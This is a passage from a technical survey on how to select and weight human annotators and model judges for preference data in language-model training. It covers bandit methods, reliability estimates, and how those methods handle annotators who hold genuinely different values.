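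*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses conflicting judgements of the same answers to alternate between estimating each annotator's pattern of errors and estimating the hidden true preferences. It then gives reliable signals more weight in training. *RE-PO* (2025) does something similar on the MultiPref dataset and finds a large group of reliable annotators and a smaller group with much lower scores. The smaller group's labels conflict with the preferences the model has learned so far, perhaps because these annotators are careless or because they want something else. Both methods reweight existing labels and don't choose whom to ask next.

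### Exponential weights for judges that are models

Language models now do much of the judging that people used to do, and recent work uses exponential weights to choose among models or combine them. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (Ghari, Peters and colleagues, 2026) combines the ratings of a small evaluator, trained on human ratings, with those of a large general model. The method uses occasional human labels to measure how well each did and adjusts the weights to match. Its regret against the best fixed combination is sublinear.

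Ghari and colleagues tested the combination on judging the quality of generated images, with human labels for 10% of the samples. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.336, compared with 0.315 for the small evaluator and 0.257 for the large model. The gain over the small evaluator is slight, and they report confidence intervals only for comparisons between the combination and other judges.

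Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Which LLM to pick?*, look for the best of several language models on a stream of prompts when reference answers are expensive. All the models answer every prompt, so one reference answer scores them all, and the learner can use Hedge on the prompts it checks. It gets a reference answer with a probability that rises when the models disagree and when the weights are still spread out, and divides the losses by that probability. Across ten datasets and more than 130 models, the method needed up to 71.67% fewer reference answers than other methods.

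Two further methods use statistical bandits. For each pair of answers, *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) picks one reward model to score them in place of a human labeller. It uses Thompson sampling and did better than any single reward model or a fixed group of them. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) distributes repeated queries to a model judge according to how much its scores vary. None of these studies describes a deployed system in which an adversarial bandit chooses human annotators. Turrin and colleagues and Ghari and colleagues used the closest methods, but their task was easier because a model can answer every question at low cost and the learner can then compare all the answers with the reference.

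### How the approaches compare

Finding a good labeller takes fewer questions if labellers' accuracies are assumed to be fixed. Suppose an organisation tests each of ten such labellers on 115 questions with known answers, 1,150 in total, and keeps the top scorer. That labeller's accuracy will on average be at most ten percentage points below that of the best. The regret bound for the loss version of Exp3 falls to 0.10 per question only after about 4,600 questions. But if the top scorer gets worse after the test, the organisation won't notice, while the guarantee for Exp3 still holds.

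| Approach | Main assumptions | Questions needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBTA (Zhang and colleagues) | The weighted vote is usually right | Thousands before the bound means much; fewer in the tests | Shared errors or collusion make the wrong workers look good |
| Active Teacher Selection (Freedman and colleagues) | Fixed, known β and shared values | Few, if the model is right | A change, a lie or an unexpected slip leads to confident errors |
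| Reliability estimates (Erskine and colleagues) | Fixed consistency and an outside reward | Enough overlapping verdicts to compare the trainers | Old verdicts hide a trainer's decline |
| Robust UCB (Padmanabhan and colleagues) | Errors with a fixed spread | Grows with ln T for fixed gaps | A change in an annotator's effort misleads the averages |
| Exp3 with trusted scores | Scores are correct | Thousands for ten sources | Regret stays low even if every source is bad |

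*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists annotators whose labels change over time among the common sources of error in preference data, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. An organisation could similarly use a model of its labellers to get started quickly, and keep scoring a random sample of everyone's answers to detect when the model stops fitting.

### When people want different things

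Unlike the questions discussed so far, many that developers put to labellers have no right answer, such as whether a chatbot's reply should be cautious or detailed. Freedman and colleagues note that in three influential projects on training language models, annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Some of that disagreement is error, but some reflects different preferences. Where preferences differ, there may be no single best source, only one that is best for a particular group of people or purpose.

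*Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem* (2013) describes a related difficulty. Its learner chooses which crowds to ask in order to find the right option, but the true reward for choosing a crowd is "not even well-defined". A learner can score crowds by agreement, but this treats every minority view as a mistake.

Suppose six of ten labellers prefer cautious answers and four prefer detailed ones. The two groups differ on 20% of the questions, and everyone is consistent. If the vote always follows the larger group, its members have no losses, and the other four have a loss of 1 on every contested question. Under BBTA's learning rate, the four labellers' share of the questions would fall from 40% to about 3% after 1,000 labels, if we ignore noise in the estimates. BBTA also favours questions on which the vote is uncertain, so it would use many of its labels on the contested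 questions, where there is nothing to find out, and increasingly ask only the larger group about them.

Treating the ten as one noisy teacher leads to a different mistake. Because 60% of the answers favour caution, β times the gap in quality is estimated as ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which is interpreted as a small gap and a lot of noise, even though nobody was unsure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that ignoring such differences between people can bias the estimated rewards and produce a model that serves its intended users poorly. Giving each person a separate β doesn't solve this if the model still assumes that they share one set of values. It can then only represent someone who consistently wants the opposite as answering at random, and a learner that chooses whom to ask by how informative their answers seem will stop asking that person.

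Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, so that the system asks some groups too rarely. They suggest auditing the estimates and putting fairness constraints on who is asked. They leave the question of how to combine different values to social choice theory. Kleine Buening and colleagues model each labeller's preferences separately, so they do not rank the labellers.

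Whether an organisation should concentrate its questions on a few people depends on why it asks them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority. If annotators only extend the developer's own judgement, the developer can score them against its own answers and reasonably favour those who match best. If they provide evidence about a fact, accuracy and independence both matter, because three people who think alike provide little more evidence than one. If they have authority to decide how a system should behave, giving unexpected answers often doesn't make someone a bad source, and removing that person changes who makes the decision.

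An organisation that needs both accuracy and a range of views can guarantee each labeller a minimum share of the questions. With ten labellers, a minimum of 5% each spreads half of the questions evenly and leaves the other half for the algorithm to assign. If the labellers' accuracies on factual questions differ by at most ten percentage points, the minimum lowers accuracy by at most five points compared with always asking the best labeller. For questions of value, drawing labellers at random from the people whose views should count is more suitable than any ranking, and the organisation should record how their answers split as well as which answer won.
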